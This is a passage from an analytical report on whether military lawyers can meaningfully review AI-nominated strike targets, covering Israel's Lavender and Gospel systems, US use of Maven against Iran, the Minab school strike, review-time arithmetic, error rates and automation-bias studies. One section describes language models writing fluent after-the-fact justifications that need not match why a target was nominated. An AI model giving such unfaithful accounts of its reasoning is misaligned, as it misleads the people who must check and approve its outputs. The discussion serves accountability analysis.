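Solomon had no reason to flatter the lawyers, so his account is good evidence that they imposed conditions on some planned air strikes. It is much weaker evidence of how many, because he put the number of lost targets at "dozens, hundreds, even thousands", which is too wide a range to be a count. He also argued that international law permits far more force than the lawyers allow, and proposed cutting off Gaza City's water, food and electricity to force civilians out. That would be very hard to reconcile with the ban on starving civilians as a method of warfare, so some of what he calls obstruction is required by law.

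In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, quoted six intelligence officers who gave a very different account of Lavender's early use. They said officers had broad permission to treat people it marked as junior militants as targets, after a check that might confirm only that the person was a man. Later reporting also described general authorisations with casualty thresholds, the numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category or treats inclusion in Lavender as enough to make someone a target.

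These accounts conflict less directly than they seem to. The officers who spoke to +972 worked in intelligence and would not necessarily have known what a lawyer did later. A lawyer could also have approved an order allowing a type of strike without opening the file on a particular man. Ofir's defence of the corps is consistent with this. He was responding to *NAZA*, a documentary that Fabian describes in *IDF’s top lawyer* as centring on allegations that Israel used artificial intelligence to kill civilians intentionally. According to Ynetnews' *‘The film distorts reality’*, Ofir said that his officers take part in validating targets and drafting orders. That establishes that they were involved, but not that they reviewed every strike individually.

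Ofir also argued that an indifferent army would not count the civilians it expected to kill. Collateral damage estimates do help commanders change or cancel attacks, and he says commanders did this many times in this war. But the charge in the film is that commanders approved strikes they expected to kill hundreds of civilians. Making these estimates does not answer that charge, because an army can estimate a number carefully and then accept it. The IDF has not published the figures that would answer it, which are the numbers of expected deaths that lawyers approved and refused.

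Even when lawyers genuinely review each target, they can permit more harm if the aims of a war change. A senior legal officer told The Jerusalem Post that Israel's goals had been modest in earlier rounds of fighting, but that the government now wanted to destroy Hamas's capacity to fight and to govern, so striking targets that had once seemed minor offered a greater military advantage. In the first weeks of the war, Zimuki had already reported in *'International defenders'* that the lawyers were expected to act with less restraint. Under the officer's reasoning, a lawyer using the same checklist and expecting the same civilian deaths could refuse a strike in 2014 and approve it in 2023. Critics would reply that the rule requires a "concrete and direct" advantage from each attack, and that destroying Hamas is too broad an aim to count in full towards the advantage of striking every warehouse.

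Banco, Landay and Pamuk (2025), in *Israeli military lawyers warned there was evidence of Gaza war crimes*, reported for Reuters on American intelligence gathered in 2024. Five former US officials told them that Israeli military lawyers had warned of evidence that could support war crimes charges over the campaign in Gaza. Two of them said the material did not circulate widely in Washington until shortly before a congressional briefing that December, according to the version in The Jerusalem Post.

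This evidence is indirect, since it comes from unnamed Americans describing intelligence about what Israelis had said. The former officials took the intelligence to show doubts inside the Israeli military about the legality of its tactics. If so, approving individual targets had not reassured the lawyers about the campaign as a whole. They may have been worried about strikes they never reviewed, or about strikes they had approved based on information that turned out to be wrong.

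### The 2006 judgment on targeted killings

No court approves Israeli strikes in advance, but the Supreme Court has set conditions for them. In December 2006 it ruled on a petition by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel challenging the policy of killing suspected militants in Gaza and the West Bank. The court refused to declare targeted killing always lawful or always unlawful. It treated the militants as civilians, who lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities. Someone who joins an armed group and carries out repeated attacks does not regain protection while resting between them.

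The court added four requirements. The army must have well-founded information about the person's identity and activities. It may not kill someone if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without undue risk to soldiers. The expected harm to nearby civilians must be proportionate. After the attack, there must be a thorough and independent investigation of the circumstances and of whether the army identified the right person.

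The IDF has since moved away from part of this reasoning. Under its current test, membership of Hamas's military wing is enough to make someone a lawful target. Articles of War notes that the United States shares this view. Schmitt and Merriam suggest that the IDF found the court's approach ill suited to its recent conflicts.

The change brings the output of software such as Lavender much closer to answering the legal question, so an error in that output does more damage. The 2006 test requires the adviser to know what a man has done and whether soldiers could arrest him, while the membership test mainly requires knowing whether he belongs to the military wing, which phone records and contacts in a database can suggest. A Hamas clerk whose contacts resemble a fighter's is a civilian under either test, but the membership test gives the adviser less reason to ask what he does.

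Schmitt and Merriam emphasise that the court's review of military conduct is real and that it has heard petitions during fighting. In an earlier case it banned the army from using neighbours to warn people whose homes soldiers were about to raid. But since about 2009 the court has appeared to defer more to the government in cases about the conduct of hostilities. That leaves the military's own lawyers with more of the responsibility for applying the 2006 conditions.

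### Adviser and prosecutor

The court's demand for an independent investigation is hard to reconcile with the Military Advocate General's double role. Suppose the IDF bombs the warehouse and kills fifteen patients in the clinic. The Advocate General would decide whether to open a criminal investigation, even though officers from the Advocate General's own corps had approved the target. Finding the strike obviously unlawful would also mean finding fault with the corps's advice.

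Advisers and prosecutors in the corps report through separate chains that meet only at the Advocate General. When the facts are unclear, the Advocate General can order a preliminary assessment by a team led by a major general and made up mainly of senior reservists with operational and legal backgrounds. Schmitt and Merriam see an advantage in the reporting structure, because an adviser who reports to other lawyers has more reason to report a suspicious strike than one who works for the commander. But the Advocate General still has a conflict of interest as the head of both chains.

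The International Law Department also helps defend Israel abroad. Its official duties include public relations and contesting legal proceedings against the state, and some of its lawyers work full-time to protect soldiers from arrest in foreign countries. A lawyer who warns during a war that a practice is unlawful may therefore create evidence against a position that colleagues will later have to defend.

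The investigations have moved slowly. In November 2026 Ofir said that the military had initially identified more than 1,000 incidents from the war for examination, and had completed just over 150 assessments, with hundreds still under way. *Military Justice in the Israel Defense Forces*, Schmitt's guide in Just Security, explains five decisions that the IDF announced in August 2026 on incidents with casualties among aid workers and Palestinian civilians. Military prosecutors referred two for criminal investigation and found no reasonable suspicion of a crime in the other three. UA.News' *Israel indicts military personnel over Gaza actions* reports that Ofir has also disclosed several indictments over conduct in Gaza. The military did not specify the alleged offences, so it is unclear whether the corps has ever prosecuted anyone for a strike that its lawyers approved.

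### The Sde Teiman leak and the change of leadership

Tomer-Yerushalmi resigned as head of the corps at the end of October 2025 over a case unrelated to targeting. Military prosecutors had charged five reservists over the alleged abuse of a Palestinian detainee at Sde Teiman, a detention facility in southern Israel. The arrests provoked protests, and right-wing politicians accused the lawyers of persecuting soldiers in wartime. Tomer-Yerushalmi acknowledged that she had then approved the leak of security footage to the media, which she said was meant to counter false propaganda against the military's law enforcement authorities. Ynetnews' *Katz taps ex-Defense Ministry legal adviser as next IDF top lawyer* reports that police arrested her days after she resigned.

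The prosecutors later dropped the charges against the reservists, partly because Israel had released the detainee to Gaza, which made it hard for him to testify. Zamir dismissed Tomer-Yerushalmi from the army in May 2026 while the criminal case against her was still open. Her deputy had retired by then, and the chief military prosecutor and the operations prosecutor remained suspended, according to Ynetnews' *IDF chief dismisses former top military lawyer over Sde Teiman affair*.

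Under Israeli law, the defence minister appoints the Military Advocate General on the chief of staff's recommendation. The minister, Israel Katz, wanted an outsider and chose Itai Ofir, who was the Defence Ministry's legal adviser from 2017 to 2024. Katz said he expected Ofir to do much more than deal with the aftermath of the leak. In Israel National News' *Defense Minister Katz appoints Adv. Itai Ofir as Military Advocate General*, he puts the protection of soldiers first among the principles that should guide the corps, and promises that Ofir will take no part in "blood libels" against them. The Advocate General has to decide whether to prosecute soldiers, and a minister should not publicly promise the outcome beforehand.

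Ofir has since opened investigations and filed charges, so he has not simply carried out the promise. In his June 2026 speech, he called for a military legal system that is both independent and involved in operations, and said that soldiers' conduct must sometimes lead to enforcement. Kikar HaShabbat reported that he also named restoring the trust of commanders, soldiers and the public as one of his two main goals. Earning commanders' trust may get his lawyers into more of the meetings where officers choose targets, but it may also make it harder for them to refuse a strike.

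Roni Katzir, the wartime head of the International Law Department, retired, and the officer chosen to replace him was caught up in the leak investigation. Two colonels then ran the department jointly, one handling operational advice and the other advice on investigations and foreign war crimes cases.

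## Whether legal review can keep pace with machine nomination

A lawyer who sits in the command post, as Ofir wants, still needs time to read the file. The time available depends on how many target nominations arrive and how many lawyers share them. American and Israeli officers have given impressive figures for the speed of their targeting, but most of these figures are for targets that a force has struck or could strike. Lawyers usually have more nominations than that to review.

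### What the published rates count

The best-known Israeli figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until January 2023. He told Ynet before the Gaza war that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that during the eleven days of fighting in May 2021 its new targeting system produced 100 in a day, and the military attacked half of them. That is a rise of more than 700-fold in the daily rate, but it compares ordinary years with a short war. At 100 a day, the system would have produced about 1,100 targets over the eleven days, which would have taken 22 years at the old pace.

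Kochavi did not explain what counted as a target. If he meant suggestions that an analyst had accepted, the lawyers had about 100 new files a day to read. If he meant entries in the target bank that a lawyer had already rated, the lawyers had read that many plus any they turned down.

General Michael Kurilla used to lead US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In an April 2026 talk at Vanderbilt University, reported by Lyngaas, he said the command had built a system that let it "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with capacity for more. His figure describes what the system could do, and a thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. To prosecute a target is to carry an attack on it through to the end. "Dynamically" suggests targets that appear during operations, when lawyers have the least time, though Kurilla may have used the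 word loosely.

His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, used the same system in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Cooper and his command then announced running totals. Rudaw reported the first, from the fifth day, and later ones appeared in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Cites Air Superiority and 8,000 Strikes in Operations Against Iran* (2026). On 25 March, Cooper said in a video reported by The Jerusalem Post that his forces had struck their 10,000th target "just hours ago".

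| Claim | Origin | What it counts | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a year in Gaza, before 2021 | Kochavi | Targets produced | 0.14 |
| 100 a day in Gaza, May 2021 | Kochavi | Targets produced, half of them attacked | 100 |
| Over 1,000 every 24 hours | Kurilla, in Lyngaas | Targets the system could attack | Over 1,000 |
| Over 1,000 in Iran in the first 24 hours | Los Angeles Times | Targets hit | Over 1,000 |
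| Nearly 2,000 in under 100 hours | Cooper, in Rudaw | Targets struck | About 480 |
| Over 5,000 in 10 days | Central Command, in Mobility Engineering Technology | Targets struck | Over 500 |
| Over 8,000 in three weeks | Central Command, in Kurdistan24 | Targets hit | About 380 |
| Over 10,000 in about 25 days | Cooper, in The Jerusalem Post | Targets struck | About 400 |

The running totals are the command's own count of its progress. Cooper called all 10,000 "military targets" in remarks quoted by Israel National News, although legal review is supposed to establish, among other things, whether a target is military. The first day's total presumably includes the school in Minab. The March figure is not final, because the Pentagon says the operation ended on 5 May (LaPorta, 2026, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*).

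A target is also different from a strike. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, which may have been a single entry on the target list. A naval base could be one entry or dozens. Kurdistan24 uses the terms interchangeably, reporting 8,000 strikes in its headline and 8,000 targets in its text.

If the command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 2,000 in the first 100, its rate fell from about 42 an hour on the first day to about 13 an hour afterwards. Opening days are unusual because staff can choose the targets beforehand. Cooper told reporters that this one was "nearly double the scale" of the first day of the 2003 Iraq war, according to The Times of Israel. If he meant the number of targets, American lawyers faced roughly 500 on the first day in 2003, long before Maven existed.

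None of these figures is a count of legal reviews. If a lawyer reviewed every target individually, there were at least as many reviews as targets struck, and probably more, because staff also prepare targets that nobody attacks. At Kochavi's ratio of two targets produced for each one attacked, 1,000 targets struck would have meant 2,000 reviews. Nobody has shown that the American ratio is similar, and a force that uses criteria approval could need far fewer reviews.

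### Lawyer-hours and queues

Suppose that 1,000 nominations arrive in a day and a lawyer spends 20 minutes reviewing each one. For the invented warehouse beside the clinic, that might be enough time to read the file, look at the imagery, question an analyst about the phone call and write down conditions. Reviewing all 1,000 nominations would take about 333 hours, so the headquarters would need 34 lawyers working ten hours each.

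Now suppose it has six advisers. They have 3,600 minutes between them, or 3.6 minutes per target. In that time, an adviser could read a summary and check that somebody had compared the coordinates with the no-strike list. Spending 20 minutes on the warehouse would use the time for more than four other targets.

The number of lawyers needed depends heavily on the assumed review time. Nine lawyers could handle 1,000 nominations at five minutes per target, but the headquarters would need 100 lawyers if each target took an hour.

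Even 34 lawyers would have almost no slack, because they would be busy 98 per cent of the time. Nominations do not arrive at even intervals, and some files take much longer than others, so a queue forms even when there are enough lawyers on average. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for a single reviewer. It assumes that nominations arrive at random and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, then

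average wait before a review starts = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average review time

If a lawyer is busy half the time, the average target waits 20 minutes, the length of one review in this example. The wait rises to 80 minutes when the lawyer is busy 80 per cent of the time, three hours at 90 per cent, and more than six hours at 95 per cent.

The wait for review rises steeply as a lawyer gets busier, because there are fewer quiet periods in which to catch up. One long argument about a hospital delays the next target and most of those behind it. A lawyer who needs 20 minutes per file is busy half the time if 1.5 nominations arrive each hour, and 90 per cent of the time if 2.7 arrive. Those extra 1.2 nominations an hour make the wait nine times as long. If four arrive each hour, the lawyer cannot keep up, and about ten targets will be waiting after ten hours.

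If ten lawyers share one queue and each is busy 90 per cent of the time, the same assumptions give an average wait of about 13 minutes instead of three hours, because a long review occupies only one of them. This favours keeping lawyers together at a large headquarters. Placing one lawyer with each unit has other advantages, such as letting the lawyer hear about a strike early, but with separate queues one lawyer can fall hours behind while another has nothing to do.

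The absence of a backlog is weak evidence that legal review is working. A queue at a military headquarters is unlikely to grow for long, because a target such as a missile launcher may move before a lawyer reviews its file. Either someone will decide without the lawyer, or the lawyer will read faster. Six lawyers who spend 3.6 minutes on each target would keep pace with 1,000 nominations a day, even if that was too little time to assess each one properly.

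### How review could keep up

Staff prepare many targets months or years before a strike, so these do not need a lawyer's attention on the day. One lawyer who reviewed 30 targets a day at 20 minutes each could finish 1,000 in 34 working days. A small team could therefore carefully review 1,000 prepared targets for the opening day of a campaign if it started early enough. The lawyers would still need to check before the strike whether anything had changed, but this usually takes less time than a first review.

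Equipment that is plainly military also needs little legal analysis. By the fifth day of the war, Cooper said, American forces had destroyed 17 Iranian ships, including a submarine. A warship is a military objective by its nature, and at sea it has no civilian buildings around it. The adviser mainly has to know that the ship has been correctly identified and that its crew has not surrendered. Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 targets were of this kind. The share could be large in a campaign against another state's navy, missiles and air defences, but it would be much smaller in a war against an armed group that operates from apartment blocks.

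This difference makes it possible to sort cases by difficulty. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 nominations are equipment far from civilians and take two minutes each. Reviewing them takes 30 lawyer-hours. Six lawyers working ten hours each then have 30 hours left for the other 100 nominations, or 18 minutes per nomination. That is close to the full 20 minutes, compared with the 3.6 minutes each target would get if the lawyers divided their time equally.

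Sorting cases also shortens the wait. The formula for a single reviewer assumes that review times vary widely. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be half as long. With a separate queue for quick cases, the nomination of a warship would not have to wait behind a two-hour discussion of a dual-use power station.

Under a sensible sorting rule, legal advisers would spend more time on targets that are military only because of their current use, such as the warehouse, than on those that are military by nature. They would also spend more time on people than on equipment, and more on targets that are near civilians or have old intelligence in their files. Forces already do some of this through optional intelligence vetting and casualty thresholds.

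Forces can also add lawyers, as Israel did with its reservists. Thirty-four lawyers is less than 1 per cent of America's active-duty military attorneys, though most of those attorneys do other work and would need training and security clearances before they could review targets. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that the need for legal experts at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it, will only grow.

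The software could give lawyers more time. Staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. A commander could keep the strike's scheduled time and give lawyers the hours saved for their review.

### How it could fall behind

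According to these officials, the hours saved were not spent on checking. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which left less time to finalize targets. The officials attributed the Minab strike to many smaller decisions and preventable failures, including haste, outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its report, and Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault. But the officials were directly involved in the investigation, so theirs is the best available account of how pace affected a particular target.

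The United States chose the date of the attack, so it was partly responsible for the shortage of time. The Los Angeles Times reported that United Nations investigators concluded the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the school was a military target. Ezekannagha's allowance for a unit under artillery fire does not apply to a government that attacked a building its own planners had for years listed as a military site.

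Minab also shows the main weakness of sorting. The database still classified the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so a rule that relied on the database would probably have put it among the easy cases. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the military base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. A lawyer with 20 minutes might have looked at a recent image and asked about the football pitch, but a lawyer with two minutes and a record listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility would have had little reason to do so.

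Lawyers could guard against this by giving a random sample of the easy cases a full review. Reviewing one in ten of the 900 easy targets, at 20 minutes each, would add 30 lawyer-hours of work, or three more lawyers for a day. Random checks are good at finding a common fault, such as hundreds of records that nobody has updated in years. They would probably miss a single mistaken record, since any given target has a nine in ten chance of not being fully reviewed.

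Legal review also depends on work that other people do first. The Pentagon's civilian harm teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, which is much of what an adviser needs to judge proportionality and precautions. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. That person would have had 36 seconds per target to review 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site. Their review was never mandatory but had become routine in recent years, and the officials attributed its absence partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the teams out of planning.

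Losing these colleagues slows lawyers down. An adviser who used to receive a map of the schools and clinics near a target now has to ask for it, search for it or do without. The average review may therefore need more than 20 minutes, when the number of nominations leaves less than four minutes for each.

Kurilla said that in Afghanistan around 2010, the difficulty of gathering and analysing data to find targets limited the pace of operations. Data analytics and then AI removed much of that limit, and according to Lyngaas, the military then needed more people to review and approve targets and to carry out the strikes. Faster nomination therefore adds to the work of lawyers and commanders later in the process unless the force also adds people or raises the standard for a nomination.

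At a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026, Military Times). The same doubt applies when the person approving is a lawyer.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, none of them as a representative of the Pentagon or of the military's lawyers, who could have told the commission how long a review takes. The witnesses are Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, and Joe Chapa, a research fellow at an applied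 ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

The hearing record includes Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), made on behalf of many organisations and individuals. The signatories argue that using AI in the targeting process increases the speed and scale of attacks in ways that create significant new risks for accountability. They want companies and states to stop supplying AI systems for that process. This demand goes well beyond staffing, since a force with enough lawyers and a slower schedule could meet the objection about speed and still use the software.

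Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, adds that such systems can produce more data than people can process. She warns that a partly invented intelligence assessment could feed into a target recommendation that somebody approves in seconds. Her example is hypothetical. Minab is more informative because the error was ordinary, an old record that nobody had corrected, and staff had several chances to catch it. It remains unclear why some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence for signs that a target should be disqualified. This automated check takes almost no lawyer time, but somebody has to investigate each warning, which adds work to the same review queue.

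### The missing figures

No armed force publishes how long its lawyers spend on a target or how many nominations they refuse. Outsiders can therefore calculate what a given rate would require, but they can't say whether Central Command had six or sixty lawyers for its first thousand targets, or whether those lawyers started in January or on the last weekend of February.

The Pentagon may not have all the figures itself. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir. A force that does not record which nominations came from software cannot work out how often its lawyers reject them, or whether they reject them more often than nominations analysts made without software.

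A refusal rate alone would be hard to interpret. If lawyers refuse one nomination in a thousand, they may be willing to approve almost anything, or the analysts may have learned what the lawyers will accept and stopped sending the rest. A refusal rate also misses the many good reviews that end in approval with a condition, such as a smaller bomb or a night-time strike. Useful figures would include the time per review, the share of approvals with conditions and the number of targets that lawyers sent back for more intelligence, each broken down by type of target. A force could also put faulty files into an exercise without telling the lawyers and compare how many they caught with 20 minutes per file and with four.

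Congress could ask for these numbers. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) urged its members in November to question defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The Minab investigation is another possible source. By September it had been nearly complete for several months, according to officials. Cooper told members of Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, but he has not made clear how much of the report the public will see.

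## What an adviser can know about why a system nominated a target

Extra time for legal review is useful only if the adviser has something to examine. Suppose software flags a man in his thirties as a probable fighter, and an analyst turns the result into a target nomination. The target package gives his name, his apartment's address, a score of 91 out of 100 and two sentences linking him to an armed group. To assess the nomination, a lawyer might ask for the data on the man, the features (measured facts that the model uses, such as how often someone changes phones) that raised his score, the system's error rate for people in his situation, and the candidates it ranked below him. A force can provide some of these far more easily than others.

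### The data, and whether a machine was involved

The data are usually the easiest to get, since a recording or a photograph exists whether or not software used it. Israeli analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. An adviser sitting next to the analyst could in principle look at the same screen. But an intelligence agency may hide an informant's identity even from a lawyer with a security clearance.

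Senior commanders saw less than the analysts did. The investigation found that the intelligence reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post, and he was not sure the person preparing the report knew the difference either. These reports are not direct evidence of what lawyers received. But if the lawyers who reviewed entries for the target bank worked from similar reports, they would have had to ask whether a machine was involved.

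A lawyer needs to know where a finding came from to count the evidence properly. Suppose a man's file lists his score and an intercepted call. If the call helped raise the score, it is counted twice. According to two people, at the start of the Gaza war the Israeli army reduced the human-derived intelligence it required to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. If the software had already used that piece, the nomination had no independent support.

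American records may have a similar gap, since the Pentagon could not say whether AI played a part in the 2024 Iraq strikes that Hehir mentions.

### What raised the score

In a 2024 analysis, Human Rights Watch described the technique that Lavender probably uses. Developers start with people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. An algorithm finds characteristics these people share, searches for them in everyone else, and gives each person a score. Officers choose the score above which someone may become a target. The description comes from a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer, and Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool that uses the same technology.

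Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that factors that could raise a score included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently switching addresses and phone numbers, and appearing in Hamas files. Hamas's own records might settle whether a man is a militant, but a change of address is weak evidence in a war that has driven most people from their homes. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that repeated moves and borrowed handsets may only reflect displacement and attempts to survive. If the man's score of 91 rests mostly on moving house four times, a lawyer with no technical training can see the problem, provided someone mentions the moves.

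Other mistaken assumptions are harder to notice. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives the example of software that identifies threats by the way people walk. It could mistake a civilian with a disability for a threat if the training data did not include that person's gait. Greipl adds that officers are most likely to miss such errors when the output matches what they already believed.

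Some machine-learning systems allow at least some of this scrutiny, although Human Rights Watch argues that by design they do not. People can read some simple models line by line. For others, engineers can estimate how much each feature contributed, or change one fact, such as the number of moves, and run the model again to see whether the score falls. These methods show what the model responded to, but somebody still has to judge whether it was a good reason. They also become less informative when one model feeds another. Gospel draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms, according to the Post, so an explanation of its final output could correctly name "suspected tunnel entrance" as the main factor without revealing that an earlier model had mistaken a well for a tunnel.

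### The candidates ranked lower

A lawyer reviewing a warehouse as a target may want to see the alternatives, such as a rocket store in the fields that the software ranked lower. When the target is a person, the candidates just below the cut-off are also informative. If the cut-off is 90, a man who scored 89 is not on the list, although the evidence on him may be almost identical to the evidence on a man who scored 90. If the cut-off was 95 last week, the man who scored 90 is on today's list because an officer lowered it, although nobody has learned anything new about him.

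Analysts could query Gospel, so they may have been able to call up other candidates. The published accounts do not describe either a screen that shows lawyers the rejected candidates or a history of the cut-off. Neither would require examining the model's internal workings, because a sorted list of candidates and a dated record of who changed the cut-off would be enough.

### Justifications written by language models

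A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can explain each nomination in clear prose, but its explanation may not match the reasons the target was nominated. Suppose a ranking model puts the warehouse near the top of its list because of the night-time trucks. A language model then receives the target folder and an instruction to justify the nomination. It writes that repeated night deliveries, an intercepted reference to "the long ones" and the choice of a site next to a clinic are together consistent with weapons storage.

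Every fact in that paragraph may be in the folder, but the ranking model may never have used the phone call. The language model wrote a justification for the nomination after the fact, as a lawyer might write a good brief for a decision someone else made for other reasons. The same problem arises if one language model both recommends the target and explains the recommendation. It produces the explanation by generating likely text, not by recording the calculation that led to the recommendation. The explanation may match that calculation, but fluent wording is no evidence that it does.

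An adviser can still use this sort of justification as a list of claims to check. The adviser can open the transcript, see whether the call exists and ask for a second translation. To find out whether the call affected the recommendation, engineers would have to remove it from the folder and run the system again. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also tests what models do, by placing language models in simulated conflicts and measuring how often they choose civilian and dual-use targets. A high rate of civilian targets would be a warning even if the model gave good reasons for its choices.

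### Why a score of 91 is not a 91 per cent chance

The man's score may not be a probability. Many models produce scores that only rank people, so a score of 91 means only that he ranks above someone with a score of 90. An adviser can read it as a 91 per cent chance that he is a member of the group only if somebody has checked that about 91 of every 100 people with that score were members.

Even then, the figure would be the chance that he fits whatever category the developers used. If they trained the model on people with suspected links to Hamas, a correct result could be a fighter, a clerk or a fighter's cousin, and the law treats these people differently. A membership score also doesn't measure the expected harm to civilians. That harm can make a strike on a confirmed fighter unlawful, for example if it would kill thirty neighbours and the force could wait until he leaves the building.

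Brookings (2020) distinguishes prediction, which infers missing data, from judgment, which decides how much the possible outcomes matter. Lavender predicts membership. Whether the expected deaths of neighbours are excessive is a judgment, and better data on the man's phone will not settle it. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research institute, describes how complex legal and ethical judgments turn into numeric thresholds in war. A busy headquarters can apply a threshold quickly, but whoever set it has already made a legal choice.

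The error rate can mislead as well, even when it sounds excellent. Take an invented territory with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. A system finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everybody else:

- 90 per cent of 20,000 fighters is 18,000 people.
- 1 per cent of 980,000 others is 9,800 people.
- The list therefore has 27,800 names, and 9,800 of them, or 35 per cent, are wrong.

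The system lists 1 per cent of the civilians in this territory, but they make up 35 per cent of the list because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1. An adviser who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate on civilians" could easily think that only 1 per cent of the people on the list are civilians.

The result also changes with the circumstances, as these variations on the example show.

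| Circumstances | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| The system wrongly flags 0.2% of others, not 1% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 10% |
| Only 2,000 of the 1,000,000 adults are fighters | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |
| Analysts remove the women, who are half of the civilians listed | 18,000 | 4,900 | 21% |

The third case could arise if a force moved a system, unchanged, from an area with many fighters to one with few. The last case resembles the early checks on Lavender's output, which at times reportedly confirmed only that the target was a man. Even if we generously assume that half of the wrongly listed civilians are women, that check leaves more than one name in five wrong. A check by an analyst with independent evidence could do much better.

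The best-known real error rate is for Lavender. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that sources described an internal assessment in which roughly one in ten identifications was wrong, and notes that nobody has independently audited it. If that rate held for all of the 37,000 people whom the system reportedly marked, about 3,700 were not members. The rate is the share of the list that was wrong, which is what an adviser needs to know, but it doesn't show how the army established who was really a member or whether the rate stayed the same once the war had displaced most of the population.

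Internal audits found that some related tools for processing Arabic did not recognize key slang, according to two former senior leaders. For example, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these coded conversations from ones about fruit. An adviser who knew this would ask for a human translation before relying on an intercepted call. It is unclear whether the findings reached the lawyers.

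When a company supplies the software, its contract can limit an adviser's access to test results. The Israeli intelligence unit responsible for Gospel considered hiring firms such as Palantir but decided to build its own tools, so its test results should belong to the army. American forces buy Maven from Palantir, so a judge advocate's access to test results or training data may depend on what the contract requires the company to hand over.

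### Do people trust the machine too much?

Many legal scholars expect officers to show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both errors appear in the experiments, though none of the published accounts describes a test of lawyers.

The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more aircraft in partly obscured pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct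 and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. A control condition offered no suggestion.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent predicted chance of switching. That chance rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an adviser more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The 16 per cent figure probably rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

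Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

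Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. They acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could explain some of this. The figure is also hard to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 45 per cent of all rounds would be nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. That probably includes many people whose first answer already agreed with the machine.

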